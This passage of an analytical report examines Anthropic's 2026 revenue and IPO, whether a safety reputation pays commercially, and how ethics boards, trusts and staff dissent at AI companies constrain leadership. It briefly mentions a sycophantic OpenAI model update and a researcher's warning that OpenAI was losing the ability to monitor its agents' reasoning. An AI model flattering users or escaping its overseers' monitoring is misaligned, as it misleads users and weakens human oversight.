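Anthropic's accounts allow a rough test. Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1* (2026) gives revenue of $11.56 billion for the second quarter of 2026 and $16.96 billion for the third. Revenue for the first nine months was $33.24 billion, about 1,200% more than a year earlier. Revenue for all of 2025 was $4.6 billion, according to CNA's *Anthropic points to AI dangers, soaring sales in IPO filing*. The table's figures for the two earlier quarters were calculated by subtracting these numbers, and the one for late 2025 is approximate.

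| Quarter | Revenue | Growth over the previous quarter |
|---|---|---|
| October–December 2025 | about $2.0 billion | |
| January–March 2026 | $4.7 billion | about 130% |
| April–June 2026 | $11.6 billion | 145% |
| July–September 2026 | $17.0 billion | 47% |

The dispute came to a head at the end of February, so it could have affected only one month of the first quarter. Revenue grew by 130% in that quarter and 145% in the next. Growth may have sped up slightly, but the difference is within the error of the calculation.

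Growth might have slowed without the publicity, and the publicity may have won about as many customers as the designation lost. Quarterly totals can't rule out either possibility, but they show that Anthropic was growing extremely fast before it refused the Pentagon.

Most of Anthropic's growth probably came from existing customers. The company reported net revenue retention of about 900%, meaning that customers from a year earlier were now spending nine times as much. Its total revenue had risen to about 13 times the earlier level. If the retention figure covers all customers, the old ones supplied about 69% of the total (9/13). They had chosen Anthropic at least five months before the dispute. Some may have approved of the refusal, but a business is unlikely to spend nine times as much because it approves of a supplier's principles.

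Based on the same accounts, the lost contract's full value of $200 million was about four days' revenue in the first quarter and about one day's in the third.

### A listing at $83 a share

Anthropic sold about 980 million shares at $83 each in its public offering, raising $81.3 billion, more than any earlier public offering. The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026) put the company's value at that price at about $1.1 trillion, or $1.5 trillion including shares it may still have to issue, for instance to staff. The shares began trading on the Nasdaq on 19 November, opening at $111.50 and closing at $97.17, which valued the company at about $1.76 trillion with those extra shares included.

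The next morning the shares fell back towards $83 before the market opened, on the day that Michael repeated on CNBC that Anthropic was a supply chain risk. One day of trading is far too little for an event study to show whether his remarks caused the fall, and investors had known about the designation since March. The Korea Times' *Anthropic tops SpaceX with record $2 trillion Nasdaq debut* (2026) reported that buyers were already taking quick profits on the first day, while the main indexes fell.

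The longer history doesn't show a premium for responsibility either. Semafor's *Anthropic reportedly preparing for IPO* (2025) reported a private funding round at a $300 billion valuation in December 2025. By June 2026, more than three months into the fight with the Pentagon, the company was valued at $965 billion, about 3.2 times as much. Quarterly revenue rose almost sixfold over roughly the same period, so sales growth alone could easily explain the higher valuation.

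### What Anthropic told investors

Anthropic's statements in its prospectus deserve more weight than its blog posts because investors can sue over a misleading prospectus. But a company is in much more legal danger if it omits a risk than if it exaggerates one, so its lawyers tend to list everything. In CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*, Jay Ritter, an expert on share offerings at the University of Florida, notes that such long lists are common.

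Anthropic presents safety as part of what investors are buying. On the cover of its *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the company describes its legal form, a public benefit corporation, as consistent with its commitment to AI safety. Its stated purpose is the responsible development of advanced AI for the long-term benefit of humanity. In 2025, Amodei told Fortune, according to Semafor, that the company's success follows from its aim of building safe AI, because businesses want models they can control and understand.

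Anthropic warns investors in its risk factors that the same commitment could cost them money. Safety measures could slow the company down, and its public positions on regulation could bring "heightened scrutiny, political backlash, or disproportionate regulatory action", as CNA quotes the filing. The Pentagon dispute could seriously damage its reputation even if it wins in court, and Nolan reports that the company expects some customers may delay purchases, go elsewhere or demand extra protection in their contracts.

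According to *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors* (Chakravorti, 2026), Anthropic also warns that plaintiffs may use its public statements about AI risks against it. This creates a bad incentive for every developer, because a company that openly discusses a danger makes it easier for a victim to prove that it knew about the danger, and its lawyers may therefore advise it to say less.

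The statements on insurance bear directly on the externality problem. Nolan quotes Anthropic's warning that a catastrophic AI incident could be too large for any single insurer to cover, and potentially for the whole industry. Askell and colleagues had the same worry in 2019. Anthropic had $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September, so it could compensate far more victims than Character.AI can. But it has also committed to about $895 billion in purchases and leases, nearly all for computing, and in a bankruptcy its suppliers could compete with the victims for its money.

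Chakravorti, a dean at Tufts University, objects that Anthropic considers the losses AI could cause its shareholders but ignores the harm its products could do to everyone else. He wants the company to publish a second document for the public on issues such as workers losing skills because they rely on AI. His objection is partly to the law, which requires companies to disclose only what matters to investors. The same requirement applied to the filings that Allmendinger and colleagues studied.

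### The safeguards that customers notice

Amodei may well be right that businesses want models they can control. A model that follows instructions and explains its work is both safer for the person using it and a better product. The argument is less convincing for safeguards that protect people other than the customer, such as filters that block help with hacking or biological weapons, because a customer with a legitimate request mostly notices them when they get in the way.

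Anthropic has used fewer interruptions from safeguards as a selling point. When it released new models in September, it promised 85% fewer safeguard interventions on medical and biological questions and told some users to expect roughly 60% fewer per session on cybersecurity, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026). OpenAI warned customers that its Astra model's safeguards might wrongly flag legitimate work and slow or stop it.

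If Anthropic had learned to tell a doctor from a terrorist more accurately, it could intervene less often without reducing protection, and both its customers and the public would gain. Even so, Anthropic had the industry's best reputation for safety and still thought that fewer interruptions would help it sell. Axios found Anthropic's tone more commercial and OpenAI's more sober, which makes it harder to treat one company as careful and the other as careless.

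### Coding, price and computing power

Reporters mostly attribute Anthropic's growth to what Claude can do. The Business Times' *Anthropic prices blockbuster IPO at US$83 a share* (2026) credits strong demand for the company's models, particularly for Claude Code, an AI agent that writes software. CNA reports that much of the growth comes from businesses using Claude for programming and office work.

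One figure in the prospectus supports this explanation. More than 80% of a recent quarter's revenue came from models less than six months old, according to Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks*. A reputation changes slowly and covers old and new models alike, so it can't explain why the newest ones bring in almost all the money. (Part of the 80% may be routine, because existing users tend to move to the latest version whatever its merits.)

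The third quarter comes closer to a natural test. Anthropic kept its reputation, but growth fell from 145% to 47%, and the increase in dollars was also smaller than in the previous quarter. thezvi attributed the slowdown mainly to a period when Anthropic's models compared less well with OpenAI's, and expected business to recover after the release of Claude Opus 5.5. If customers were paying mainly for trust, a few months of weaker models should not have slowed growth so much.

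That is a blogger's reading, though, and other things changed in the same months, including OpenAI's fivefold price cut in July. No company can keep more than doubling every quarter anyway. The recovery is also not obvious yet. Anthropic's annualised revenue rose from $71 billion to $81 billion during October, or about 14%. Three months at that pace would be growth of about 49%, only slightly more than in the third quarter.

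Anthropic took nearly two-thirds of the money that customers spent on AI models through Vercel, a platform for software developers. Low prices can't explain Anthropic's sales, because Claude is expensive. The Chinese developer Moonshot charges half as much for Kimi K3.1 Pro as Anthropic does for Opus 5.5. Vercel's data record purchases, so they are better evidence than a survey, but they cover only the developers who use its platform.

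These developers evidently paid extra, but the same data suggest that the seller's reputation wasn't the main reason. Between April and August, the share of Vercel's text traffic that went to open models, which anyone can download and modify, rose from 13% to more than half. Customers who cared strongly about a developer's safety record would probably not have moved so much work to cheaper models so quickly. More likely, these developers kept Claude for difficult tasks and used cheaper models for the rest.

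Other figures on market share need more caution. *Meet the father of Claude*, a blog post by the investment firm Inter Capital, says Claude has 42% to 54% of businesses' AI coding work, against about 21% for OpenAI. The post calls the survey data independent, but the same percentages appear in two 2025 reports by Menlo Ventures, a venture capital firm that owns part of Anthropic and profits if people think Anthropic is winning.

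The Inter Capital post also makes the strongest claim for reputation, crediting Anthropic's legal form, governance and published safety research with making it the default choice in finance, law, defence and healthcare, where buyers check such things before they sign. Defence is an awkward example after February 2026. The claim is plausible for the other industries, since a bank's compliance department may reject a supplier that its engineers like. However, fewer than half the respondents in the Ohio State survey said their company made such checks.

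Anthropic needed more computing power to grow, because every answer Claude gives uses some. Its spending on computing and infrastructure rose by 329% in the first nine months of 2026, to about 4.3 times the earlier level, while revenue rose thirteenfold. The extra capacity allowed Anthropic to serve more customers, but each dollar spent on computing also brought in about three times as much revenue as before, so demand or prices must have held up well. Amazon and Google supplied much of the capacity. They also own shares in Anthropic and resell Claude to their customers, which gives Anthropic the benefit of a much larger sales force than a start-up could hire itself.

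The New Republic reports that two customers, widely believed to be SpaceX and Microsoft, account for about a fifth of Anthropic's revenue. If that is right, one of Anthropic's biggest customers owns xAI, which failed the AI Safety Index. Anthropic's caution is unlikely to be the reason SpaceX buys Claude.

The rival explanations partly overlap with safety, since some safety work also makes models more useful. If good engineers joined Anthropic because they trusted it, as the experiments with job advertisements suggest they might, its reputation also helped it build the models that customers now buy for their ability. Someone looking only at sales data would attribute both effects to the models' coding ability.

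### "Doom marketing"

Critics accuse Anthropic of "doom marketing", which Bloomberg Government's *Global Capitalism Bets It All on AI Future Alarming Voters* (2026) describes as promoting its products as so good that they're bad. The timing of one warning made the charge easy to believe. In June 2026, within days of filing confidentially to sell shares, the company suggested that the world might benefit from slower AI development if its global peers agreed and the agreement could be enforced.

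Anthropic gave up nothing by making that suggestion, because it didn't have to act unless its rivals joined in. *The Trillion-Dollar Pause*, a commentator's reply to the charge of hypocrisy, argues that the better evidence is what happened that spring, when the company paid "a real and continuing price" for one of its safety positions.

The Pentagon dispute fits the marketing theory badly. A company that only wanted to look principled could more easily have accepted the Pentagon's wording and advertised whatever limits it could get, roughly as OpenAI did. Anthropic instead gave up the contract and fought its own government. But the contract was worth only a few days' revenue, and once customers and staff had praised the refusal, backing down would have hurt the company too. The dispute looks like credible evidence of commitment mainly because of the designation, since nobody could have known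 in advance how much damage it would do.

Readers of Anthropic's prospectus disagree about whether it used fear to attract investors. Nolan thought its risk disclosures were perhaps the wildest ever from a company going public. thezvi thought Anthropic was playing down both the danger and its willingness to pay for safety, to sound like a normal company. Both can be right, because Nolan compared the prospectus with other companies' filings, while thezvi compared it with Anthropic's earlier warnings. If Anthropic believed that warnings of catastrophe attracted investors, it is odd that it toned them down for the largest share sale in history.

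On the day of the listing, Amodei promised that the company would take as long as necessary to be confident that its systems were safe, and would not bend to "either business or political pressure". Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO* reports the pledge in full. The training delay Amodei announced 11 days later is consistent with the pledge, but was too short to test it. Amodei and the other six founders together owned shares worth nearly $150 billion at the offer price, so they now have far more to lose from a long delay than when they started the company.

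Whether Anthropic is sincere is a separate question from whether safety pays, because both sincere and cynical warnings can attract customers or drive them away.

### OpenAI's sales, and the limits of one case

In 2025, OpenAI released a sycophantic update and faced the first lawsuits over users' deaths. *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, by capefearadvisors, puts its revenue that year at $13.07 billion, nearly three times Anthropic's, and its operating loss at $20.92 billion. (The figures come from accounts that the journalist Ed Zitron reported and the Financial Times verified, not from a public filing.) OpenAI's lead suggests that customers don't strongly prefer careful companies, but it doesn't show that carelessness pays, because OpenAI had started selling to consumers earlier and had a far larger audience.

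SpaceX sold shares in June at a valuation of about $1.77 trillion, more than Anthropic's at its offer price on the wider count. It did so despite owning xAI, with its failing grade and the scandal over Grok's sexualised images. But SpaceX also has a large rocket and satellite business, so its share price can't show what investors think of xAI alone.

Anthropic's results show that a developer can refuse a powerful customer and still prosper. They can't establish that the refusal helped, because nobody can compare Anthropic with a company that has the same models but a worse reputation.

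The result might not be the same for another company. Anthropic could afford to defy the Pentagon because its other customers were buying far more than before. A start-up that earned most of its money from defence work could have gone bankrupt by refusing the same two uses.

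## Ethics boards, company structures and staff dissent

Anthropic's leaders decided to refuse the Pentagon, so nobody else in the company had to restrain them. An internal check matters when leaders want to go ahead and someone else objects. The objection may come from staff, from directors or trustees with legal power over the company, or from an ethics board, which reviews a company's products or decisions on ethical grounds.

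### What makes a check bind

*How to design an AI ethics board* (Schuett, Reuel and Carlier, 2023) sets out the choices a company faces when it creates such a board. A few of these choices largely determine whether the company has to listen to the board. If the chief executive picks the members and can remove them, a member who objects may lose their seat. Members also need a right to information so that they learn about a product early enough to object before its release. A veto lets them stop a release, but even without one they are harder to ignore if they are free to publish their advice. Members who depend on the company's fees also have a reason to avoid objecting.

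In an invented example, a board learns of half of a company's dangerous launches in time to object, recognises 60% of those as dangerous, and persuades the company to stop half of the launches it objects to. The board would then stop 15% of dangerous launches. Giving it a veto would double that to 30%, and so would telling it about every dangerous launch in time.

| Body | Who chooses its members? | What can it block? | Who can overrule it? |
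|---|---|---|---|
| Google's external council (2019) | Google | Nothing | Google |
| Axon's ethics board (until 2022) | Axon's directors chose the first members | Nothing | Axon |
| Meta's Oversight Board | A committee chose the first members, and the board picks new ones | Meta's decisions on individual posts | Nobody, but Meta funds it |
| OpenAI Foundation | Its own directors | Any release, through its safety committee | Nobody inside the company |
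| Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust | The trustees, after consulting the company | Nothing directly, but it elects directors | The founders and employees together |

### Google's council and Axon's drones

Google announced its Advanced Technology External Advisory Council in March 2019. The eight members were to meet four times a year and publish a summary of their discussions. Many Google employees found two of the members unacceptable and petitioned to remove them. Another member, Alessandro Acquisti, announced his resignation on Twitter. Google closed the council about a week after announcing it.

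Google's council is weak evidence against advisory boards, because it never met and so gave Google no advice to ignore. The case does show how much depends on the first appointments, which Schuett and colleagues suggest leaving to a special committee with the time and expertise to choose well. The employees got their way within days, although they had no formal say.

Axon, which makes Tasers and police body cameras, is a better test because its ethics board worked for about three years. Each of the 11 members received $5,000 a year, plus $5,000 for each of the two official annual meetings they attended. The $15,000 for attending both was probably too little to buy anyone's silence. In 2019 the board advised against putting face recognition on body cameras, and Axon agreed.

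In June 2022, days after a gunman killed 19 children and two teachers at a school in Uvalde, Texas, Axon announced plans for Taser-equipped drones in schools. It had not consulted its ethics board about the plan, and most members had already advised against a much smaller trial with police. Nine of the board's 11 members resigned publicly. Axon paused the project within days of announcing it.

The board members had no veto, but their resignations may have had the same effect. Other people were also attacking the plan, and Axon gave up little by pausing a product that wasn't ready to sell, so the resignations don't fully explain the pause. The members could also resign only once, and when they did, Axon lost the nine critics who knew it best. It later set up a new advisory council to review a limited number of products.

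Appointing well-known people partly for publicity makes a company look responsible while they stay, but their prominence makes it look worse if they leave.

Meta went further than Google or Axon by agreeing to obey its board. The Oversight Board can overturn the company's decisions about posts on Facebook and Instagram, and in 2023 Schuett and colleagues knew of no other ethics board with binding powers. Meta funds the board through a trust, whose trustees it appoints, and members reportedly earn six-figure salaries. But the board's binding power covers only individual posts, not whether Meta may release an AI model. Meta may have accepted binding decisions on posts because restoring a photograph does it very little harm. Such decisions are binding only by contract, so a company that ignored one would at worst have to pay for breaking the contract.

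### OpenAI's board dismisses its chief executive

OpenAI began as a nonprofit in 2015, and in 2023 the nonprofit's directors still controlled the subsidiary that sold ChatGPT. They chose their own successors, had no duty to make money for investors and could dismiss the chief executive. On 17 November 2023 they dismissed Sam Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with them.

According to TIME's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI’s Mistakes*, Microsoft, venture capitalists and OpenAI's staff all pressed for Altman's return after the board dismissed him. The staff owned equity in a company worth more than $80 billion, and about 700 of the 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft. Altman returned within five days, and most of the directors who had dismissed him left the board.

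The directors had the legal right to replace Altman, but they couldn't make the staff work for his replacement. If the staff had left, the board would have controlled a nearly empty company. *Artificial Intelligence Developments in the Law*, an article in the Harvard Law Review, suggests that AI companies' unusual structures weaken shareholders, but that the bigger threat to a private AI company's mission may come from others around the company.

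It is less clear whether the board was defending safety. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *As Anthropic Goes Public*, notes that an independent review blamed a breakdown in trust rather than concerns about safety. Jesse Fried and Idan Reiter of Harvard Law School say safety was apparently part of the reason. Either way, the directors publicly complained about the information they were getting, and a board that can't rely on what its chief executive says will struggle to use its other powers well.

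### Guardians who do too little or too much

Fried and Reiter call such directors "mission guardians". People usually worry that guardians will do too little, because founders, investors and staff with shares all push them towards profit. In a summary of their paper, carried in EIN Presswire's *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry’s Risk*, they argue that guardians can also do too much and harm both investors and the mission.

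The first example is the ice-cream maker Ben & Jerry's. When Unilever bought the company in 2000, it accepted independent directors who could override it to protect the brand's social mission. In July 2021 those directors announced that they would not renew the licence of the company that sold the ice cream in Israel. After boycotts and lawsuits, Unilever gave the Israeli company the permanent right to sell it, against the directors' wishes.

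Gioino (2026), in *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto*, puts Unilever's loss of market value at $20 billion to $26 billion over the following months. That figure probably overstates the cost of the dispute, because Unilever also made an unpopular bid for GSK's consumer health business in those months, and its shares fell sharply when news of the bid came out.

Fried and Reiter's second example is OpenAI. The directors who distrusted Altman lost their seats, and prominent researchers later left to start competing companies. OpenAI may well have become less safe as a result. But nobody can know what would have happened if the directors had done nothing, and a board that never uses its powers for fear of losing them doesn't make a company safer. Two cases are also very few to base a general rule on.

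### OpenAI's second structure

OpenAI needed far more money than a nonprofit could raise from donors. In late 2024 investors gave it $6.6 billion on terms that would turn the money into debt unless OpenAI became a more conventional company, according to Mint's *OpenAI has deleted the word ‘safely’ from its mission*. In December 2024 OpenAI proposed to end the nonprofit's control of the business (Future of Life Institute, 2026). Critics wrote to the attorneys general of California and Delaware, arguing that the plan was illegal.

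In October 2025 OpenAI reached an agreement with both attorneys general that kept the nonprofit in charge. The business became a public benefit corporation. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, owns 26% of it and can appoint and remove all its directors. The attorneys general could have gone to court to stop the deal, a power OpenAI's critics lacked.

The foundation's Safety and Security Committee can halt a release even if the model meets OpenAI's safety thresholds. This is the strongest formal veto at any of these companies. Normally, though, an internal group advises on a model's risks, and Altman or someone he designates decides whether it is safe enough to release. To stop a release they have approved, the committee has to overrule that decision.

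Nearly all the foundation's directors also sit on the company's board, so the same people approve its growth plans and are supposed to restrain it. The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, sits only on the foundation's board. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who joined the foundation's board in September 2026, attends the company's board meetings without a vote. Ellen Aprill, a specialist in nonprofit law, told Stokel-Walker that the agreement protects the mission better than earlier proposals did, but that directors with both roles may be dazzled by the potential profits. The foundation's stake in OpenAI adds to the problem, because a delay that lowers the company's value leaves the foundation with less money for charity.

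Fried, by contrast, told Gioino that the foundation's directors are hardly more constrained than those of 2023, and he worries that less friendly successors could cause another crisis. If the structure made it hard to sell shares, he would expect OpenAI to ask the attorneys general to change the agreement.

OpenAI also removed the word "safely" from its mission statement. A scholar of nonprofit governance, writing in Mint, sees this as a significant shift. Fried thinks it matters little because the foundation must still focus on safety under its agreement with the states. Fried has the better argument about legal power, since the agreement contains specific duties and the mission statement is one sentence. The deletion may still reflect what OpenAI's leaders wanted to emphasise.

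No public case shows the committee stopping a release that Altman wanted. OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra after its own researchers raised concerns, so even that decision doesn't show what the committee would do if the chief executive insisted on a release.

### Anthropic's trust and its founders' share

Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is a group of trustees who own no stake in the company and elect some of its directors. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*, by Morley, Berger and Simmerman, the lawyers who designed the trust, describes its original rules. Anthropic chose the first trustees. Trustees serve one-year terms and appoint their successors, but must consult the company first. They can request any information they reasonably need, though Anthropic may withhold some of it, for example to protect customers' secrets.

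The trust has no veto over models. NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* points out that the trust also can't dismiss Dario Amodei, except through the directors it elects. Its influence therefore depends on how many of the seven board seats it controls.

Anthropic told investors that the trust generally elects a majority of the board. According to HeadTopics' *Anthropic IPO Filings Detail Governance Structure and Public Benefit Trust*, the trust elects three directors and shareholders elect three. The trust nominates the seventh, but can't appoint or remove that person without the consent of a board committee that the founders are expected to control, so its majority is not guaranteed. If the founders refused every nominee, the trust would have elected three of the six directors, and a tied vote would not remove a chief executive.

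The founders also control the shareholders' seats. Just before the share sale, Anthropic gave its seven founders a special share with 50.1% of the votes on general matters. They decide by majority how to vote it, so any four of them can control the result, as Protos' *Anthropic IPO Live* notes. Fried had praised Anthropic's structure in June. In The Irish Times' *After Anthropic’s public debut, will questions be asked about its unique structure?* (2026), Fried said the changes had "watered down" the trust's authority without fundamentally changing how the company is run.

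Shareholders could already abolish the trust under the original rules if a large enough majority agreed. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, an early critique, treats this as a reason to doubt that the trust could do anything shareholders disliked. Fried and Reiter call the same rule a "kill switch" and consider it Anthropic's best safeguard against an OpenAI-style crisis. Both descriptions are right, because a rule that keeps trustees from overreaching also makes it easier for them to do too little. Since the share sale, the founders and employees have been able to overrule the trust if they act together, according to thezvi's reading of the prospectus.

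That could help safety if the founders are more cautious than outside investors, and hurt it if they are not. The founders' share ends about 18 months after fewer than three of them remain in the group that holds it, according to International Business Times Australia's *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns of Uninsurable Catastrophic AI Incident*. The trust will then matter much more, but Anthropic may already have made its most dangerous decisions.

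The trustees' backgrounds are another limitation. The trustees include a global health leader, a national security expert and Ben Bernanke, a former head of the US Federal Reserve. Kingston, a professor of business ethics, noticed before the listing that the AI safety specialists had left and that nobody with similar expertise had replaced them. Christopher Stubbs, a physicist, joined in October 2026, according to CNA's *Anthropic adds former Harvard science dean to oversight body*. Trustees without experience of AI safety can still govern a company well, but they depend more on what the company's researchers tell them.

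In February, the trust didn't stop Anthropic from dropping its promise to pause. The trustees may have agreed with the change, as Williams and Freund eventually did, so this doesn't prove that the trust is powerless. On the eve of the listing, the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, published a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company". Mint's *Anthropic is not a safe AI company?* lists two Nobel laureates among the statement's supporters.

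### Who can enforce a mission?

*Public Good or Private Gain?* (Lévesque, 2026), a report for the AI Now Institute, compares OpenAI and Anthropic with Google, whose parent company is an ordinary for-profit corporation. Lévesque concludes that all three eventually follow the market and resolve every tension in favour of their financial interests. AI costs so much to develop that even a company with an unusual charter has to satisfy its funders.

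OpenAI and Anthropic, which have special company structures, score somewhat higher in the AI Safety Index than Google DeepMind, which has no such structure. If these structures made a big difference, the companies should behave very differently, but Google DeepMind is not far behind OpenAI. A comparison of three companies also can't show whether structure explains the gap.

The word "every" goes too far, though. Anthropic held back Mythos for months and gave up part of its lead. Lévesque could answer that this protected the company from lawsuits and improved its reputation. But if any sacrifice for the sake of caution counts as good business in the long run, no evidence could contradict the claim. It is easier to defend the narrower claim that no public case since 2023 shows OpenAI's foundation or Anthropic's trust forcing a chief executive to give up something valuable.

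In Delaware, where both companies are incorporated, only shareholders can sue a public benefit corporation's directors for failing to balance profit against its public purpose. Someone harmed by a model who doesn't own shares can sue over the injury, but not to enforce the company's mission. At a listed company, shareholders need to own 2% of the shares or $2 million worth, whichever is less, to bring such a lawsuit. At Anthropic's offer price, $2 million bought about 24,000 shares, so the share sale made suing possible for many more investors. Winning would be much harder, because courts generally accept the decisions of directors who are well informed and have no conflict of interest.

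State attorneys general supervise charities, so they can enforce OpenAI's mission. The rules of Anthropic's trust don't provide for a public enforcer. Morley and colleagues say they allow the company and large, long-standing groups of shareholders to enforce the trust. But an attorney general has thousands of other matters to handle and may not hear about a rushed safety test until it is over.

Elon Musk tried to enforce OpenAI's original mission through a private lawsuit. Before the trial, CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Why the Organizational Form of Corporations Matters for AI Governance* (2026) described the case as a critical test of whether companies that combine nonprofit control with profit-making can keep their public commitments. In May 2026 a federal jury ruled against Musk. Because he owns a competing developer, the verdict is weak evidence of how a court would treat a complaint from someone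 without a commercial interest.

### Staff who object

Frontier developers find good researchers hard to replace, which gives staff informal power over company decisions. Staff have not always used it to press for caution. In 2023 about 91% of OpenAI's employees threatened to leave unless Altman returned. In 2026 Jasmine Wang, then a safety researcher at OpenAI, said that 1,386 people had signed a petition asking the American government to slow AI development. She guessed that this was 8–10% of frontier developers' employees. The two campaigns differ in many ways, but employees who own shares have a stronger reason to defend the company's value than to ask for a slowdown.

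Companies can also weaken internal critics by closing their teams. Microsoft laid off its ethics and society team in March 2023, while it was adding OpenAI's models to its products. In May 2024 OpenAI disbanded its Superalignment team, which studied how to build smarter-than-human AI safely. Jan Leike, who had co-led the team, resigned, complaining that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products", and moved to Anthropic. Altman agreed that OpenAI had a lot more to do.

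Two heads of OpenAI's Preparedness team, which dealt with catastrophic risks, left the role in less than a year. Obsolete's *Top OpenAI Catastrophic Risk Official Steps Down Abruptly* reported in April 2025 that the company had divided the work among several teams and put a single advisory group in charge of governance. According to The Fletcher School's *Does AI Serve Society or Shareholders?*, OpenAI has reportedly also disbanded its mission alignment team.

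Closing a safety team doesn't prove that a company is doing less safety work. Researchers who sit with product engineers may catch problems earlier than a separate department would. But a separate team has a leader who can object on its behalf, and outsiders notice when that leader quits. OpenAI hasn't published figures on safety staff and computing power before and after each reorganisation, which would show whether the work continued.

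The public learns more from resignations, though some reveal much more than others. City AM's *Should we be worried that AI’s referees are leaving the pitch?* describes two from early 2026. Zoë Hitzig left OpenAI over its plan to put advertising in ChatGPT, where people discuss their health and relationships. OpenAI had promised that advertisers would not see private conversations. Mrinank Sharma, who led safeguards research at Anthropic, wrote of having "repeatedly seen how hard it is" to let values govern actions. Hitzig named a specific decision that readers could judge, but Sharma's remark is too general to show what happened at Anthropic.

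Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic in September 2026 drew far more attention. Coxon wrote in a post that Anthropic and OpenAI were gambling with human lives. The post had more than 123 million views within a day, according to Amuse on X's *Follow the Power*. The newsletter is partisan and supports David Sacks, a White House adviser. Sacks objected that Coxon had revealed no hidden document or incident. When WIRED asked whether Anthropic was cutting corners, Coxon answered, "No, not yet."

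That answer counts in Anthropic's favour, since an angry former employee could have said otherwise. The newsletter also complains that campaigners with shared funders spread the post, but their funding doesn't affect whether the warning is correct. Coxon was forecasting what competition would do to both companies, and the economic models of AI races give some reason to take the forecast seriously.

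Amodei published his first essay in favour of a slower pace four days after Coxon resigned. The resignation may have prompted the essay, but he may already have been writing it. Resignations also remove critics from a company, and if enough of them leave, its next decision may meet less internal opposition.

### The three researchers OpenAI dismissed

In early October 2026 OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers: Wang, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni. Korbak had been its main technical contact with METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models and had investigated the Hugging Face break-in.

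The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026) quotes public posts in which the researchers gave their account. Korbak said that OpenAI had put nothing in writing and had given only one reason, the way he communicated with METR, although talking to METR was part of his job. He believed the real reason was his repeated warnings that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor what its AI agents think. Balesni denied leaking the company's intellectual property. The three said in their letter to OpenAI's safety bodies that Balesni had removed sensitive details from material before sharing it, according to Global News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026).

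OpenAI said an investigation had found violations of clear policies on sensitive information. In a statement in ETV Bharat's *Parted Ways For 'Breach Of Trust'* (2026), the company added that the breach of trust went beyond what the letter described and that it has never dismissed anyone for raising concerns. It gave no details because it generally keeps employment matters private.

Both accounts could be partly true. An employee can break a confidentiality rule while doing useful safety work, and a company can enforce that rule more strictly against employees it finds troublesome. To judge, outsiders would need to know what the researchers shared, which rule covered it and how OpenAI had treated similar cases.

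In 2024 OpenAI dismissed Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov over alleged leaks, according to Silicon's *OpenAI Fires Two Researchers Over Information Leaks*. Aschenbrenner says the leak allegation was a pretext and that he had taken security concerns to the board. If he is right, his dismissal would also have weakened the board, because directors depend on employees to tell them what managers leave out.

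In their letter, the three researchers asked OpenAI to keep its promise to bring in outside safety assessors, preserve the ability to monitor its models, and let its researchers talk openly with safety experts elsewhere. OpenAI said it strongly agreed. thezvi, in *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, points out that a company would say this whether or not it meant it. The researchers also asked for clear rules on working with outside organisations. Writing those rules would be better evidence that OpenAI meant what it said, because employees could later hold the company to them.

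The dismissals can discourage other employees even if OpenAI had good grounds. Its staff know that three colleagues who worked on safety lost their jobs after dealing with outside groups, but they don't know exactly which dealings are forbidden. A cautious person will avoid any that might be, and so may not tell METR something that OpenAI would have been happy for it to hear.

### The boards that nobody hears about

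Google's council, Axon's resignations and Altman's dismissal are famous because they were public failures. News coverage of such cases can't show whether ethics boards usually work. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 50 companies have ethics boards and each board reviews 20 products a year. If 100 of those 1,000 reviews improve a product without publicity and two boards collapse, newspapers will report the two collapses and probably none of the improvements. They would report the same two collapses if all 50 boards had approved every product they reviewed.

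Review bodies have also influenced company decisions in a few quieter cases. According to Schuett and colleagues, DeepMind's internal review committee played a key role in deciding how to release AlphaFold, the company's system for predicting protein shapes. Axon's ethics board helped keep face recognition off body cameras. Both companies could follow the advice without giving up a major product, so these cases don't show what would happen if a lot of money were at stake.

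A board may be worth having even if the company overrules it. Managers who expect an objection have to prepare an answer, and may drop a weak plan before anyone else sees it. Members can also publish their objection or resign, and staff may support them. A written warning from the board could also help victims in court. In the two-lab example, victims who could prove their case half the time needed awards of more than 480 to deter a fast lab. If the warning raised their chances to three-quarters, awards above 320 would be enough. However, the company's lawyers may ask the board to write less down for the same reason.

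Schuett and colleagues also say a board could make things worse. Other teams may check a product less thoroughly because they assume the board will, and a part-time board may only have time for a quick look.

Their proposals aim to avoid the failures at Google and Axon. The board should choose its own later members, and nobody should be able to remove a member over a decision they dislike. It should be able to call urgent meetings without the company's permission. Staff who discover a danger could report it to the board in confidence, which might have given OpenAI's researchers a safer route than the one they took. A contract could make an outside board's decisions binding and let the company's directors overrule them only by a majority at least as large as the board's.

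The desirable features of an ethics board partly conflict. An outside board is harder to silence, but it learns less about the company than an internal board, which management can close. Full-time members understand the products better, but they are hard to find and may come to depend on the salary. Schuett and colleagues expect few companies to accept a strong outside board because it would be independent.

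A company could give up much less and still make its board easier to judge by publishing how many launches the board reviewed each year, how many objections the board raised and what happened to each one. It could leave out only details that would help an attacker.

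## Third-party audits and who pays for them

A company that publishes its ethics board's record is still reporting on itself, so outsiders who distrust the company have little reason to trust the record unless someone with nothing to gain from the result has checked it. In a third-party audit, an outside body examines a company's systems or practices against stated criteria.

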